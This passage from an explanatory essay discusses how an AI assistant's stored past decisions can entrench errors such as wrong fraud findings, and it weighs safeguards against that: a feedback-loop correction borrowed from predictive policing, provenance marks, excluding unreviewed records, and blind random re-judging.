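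"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" proposes discarding crime records in proportion to how often the system sent officers to each area. If 90% of patrols go to area A and 10% to area B, the system ignores 90% of the crimes officers find in A and 10% of those they find in B. If both areas have the same crime rate c, they then add the same amount to the record, since 0.9 × c × 0.1 equals 0.1 × c × 0.9. In a simulation of two Oakland areas where the right split of patrols was 56.7% to 43.3%, the uncorrected model sent every patrol to one area, and the corrected one settled near the right split. Including crimes that residents reported reduced the distortion but didn't remove it.

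The proof assumes that patrols find crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction might fail without this.

An assistant can apply a similar correction by giving a stored decision less weight the more it relied on earlier stored decisions. A decision that someone reached from the claimant's documents should count in full, but a draft that only followed three precedents adds no evidence. The 80 fraud findings are themselves wrong, whereas the recorded crimes in the policing model really happened and only the choice of where to look was skewed. Discounting later decisions based on the findings therefore stops the error from growing but doesn't remove it.

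### Marking where each record came from

Discounting past records requires knowing which ones the assistant helped make, which old ones nobody has checked and which ones someone has overturned. Official records often lack this information even when the error is well known. Almost a decade after *Science* retracted an article in which Hwang Woo-suk claimed to have cloned human cells, the US patent office granted him a patent on the supposed discovery. The office hadn't investigated the data, and the patent doesn't mention the retraction.

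Errors in records last because there are few good procedures for correcting them and institutions don't share what they have learned. Correction also depends too much on people pursuing it in their own interest, and someone who benefits from an error has no reason to report it. Even when the source is corrected, the error may remain in copies, such as an AI assistant's memory or a commercial database that had already picked up a mistake in a criminal record.

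There is some evidence that agents fail less often when their stored lessons link back to the source. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, examined 355 cases in which an agent with a memory failed a task that it had always solved without one. An AI judge traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed, most often a wrong one. When the researchers linked each lesson to the full log it came from and told the agent to check the log when in doubt, the agent failed 4.5% of the tasks it could normally solve, down from 6.5%. The gain is modest, since rerunning the agent without a memory gave a failure rate of 9.7%.

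Marks also let a system trust some kinds of record more than others. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) treats the choice between a retrieved document and the model's own answer as a question of probability that depends on how often documents are right in that setting. Suppose an assistant reads a claimant's documents, answers a yes-or-no question with 90% accuracy, and disagrees with the stored record. If records of that origin are right 97% of the time, and the two sources err independently, the chance that the record is right is

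0.97 × 0.10 / (0.97 × 0.10 + 0.03 × 0.90) = 78%

If they are right only 70% of the time, the chance is 21%.

Marking new records is fairly easy, but marking old ones takes staff time and may be impossible where their origin is lost, as in the Michigan files that didn't show whether a person or a computer had made the decision. A warning alone isn't enough either. When Yao and colleagues told DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria took precedence, the influence of the recorded decisions fell only from 39 points to 22.

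### Keeping records out of the store

An agency can stop an AI agent from retrieving any old records that haven't been reviewed. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a search tool that leaves out general case law because higher courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions, and software can't reliably detect which ones. The tool searches past briefs, internal documents and public directives instead.

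The drawback is that the assistant also loses the good records, which are the large majority in that example. Hiding only the old decisions and leaving the facts visible can still sway new decisions. Yao and colleagues found that, with past decisions hidden, six Claude and GPT models approved a borderline request 13 to 41 percentage points less often beside cases that deserved approval than beside cases that deserved denial. A strong case probably makes a borderline one look weak.

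The set of cases that replaces the old records doesn't have to be large. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, the health agent did as well with 248 carefully selected cases as with 784. An agency could pay experts to judge a few hundred. Where written rules determine the answer, it may not need past cases.

Keeping the assistant's own decisions out of the store prevents the growth in the fraud example, but the store stays 80% wrong. If reviewers catch 20% of the errors, this is worse than saving everything, because their corrections never reach the store. The assistant would keep making 72 wrong decisions a month, while saving everything would reduce that to 63. A better rule is to add a new decision only if someone has judged the case from the original documents without seeing the assistant's draft.

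The reference set for scoring needs the same rule, and a decision doesn't qualify just because a reviewer who saw the draft approved it. This makes the reference set smaller, and evaluators have to renew it as the rules change.

### Judging a random share afresh

The remaining safeguard provides the cases that the others need. Each month, the agency picks a random share of the assistant's decisions, including approved ones that nobody has questioned, and has people judge them blind from the original documents, as with the Michigan files. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that people rely too heavily on an AI's recommendation less often when they decide before seeing it. The random draw is like sending an officer to areas at random in the policing model, which Ensign and colleagues show would reveal that the areas have equal crime rates.

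Suppose the 100 claims in the fraud example are among 10,000 decisions a month, and the agency rejudges 1% of all decisions. If reviewers catch 5% of errors, about 0.9% of all decisions are wrong for this reason. Over five months, the 500 rejudged cases would include four or five of these errors on average, and the chance of including none is about 1%.

Five months is a long wait for the people wrongly accused, and drawing extra files from the kinds of claim where the old system is known to have failed would find the error sooner. With two independent half-hour readings per case, the 1% sample takes 100 hours a month, plus time to settle disagreements.

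It is worth paying to keep testing a system after it passes its first test, because its memory keeps changing after launch. Zhang and colleagues let a GPT-5.5 agent manage its own memory over 400 steps of a puzzle test. Its accuracy rose from 78% without a memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%, so an evaluation at the peak would have missed the decline.
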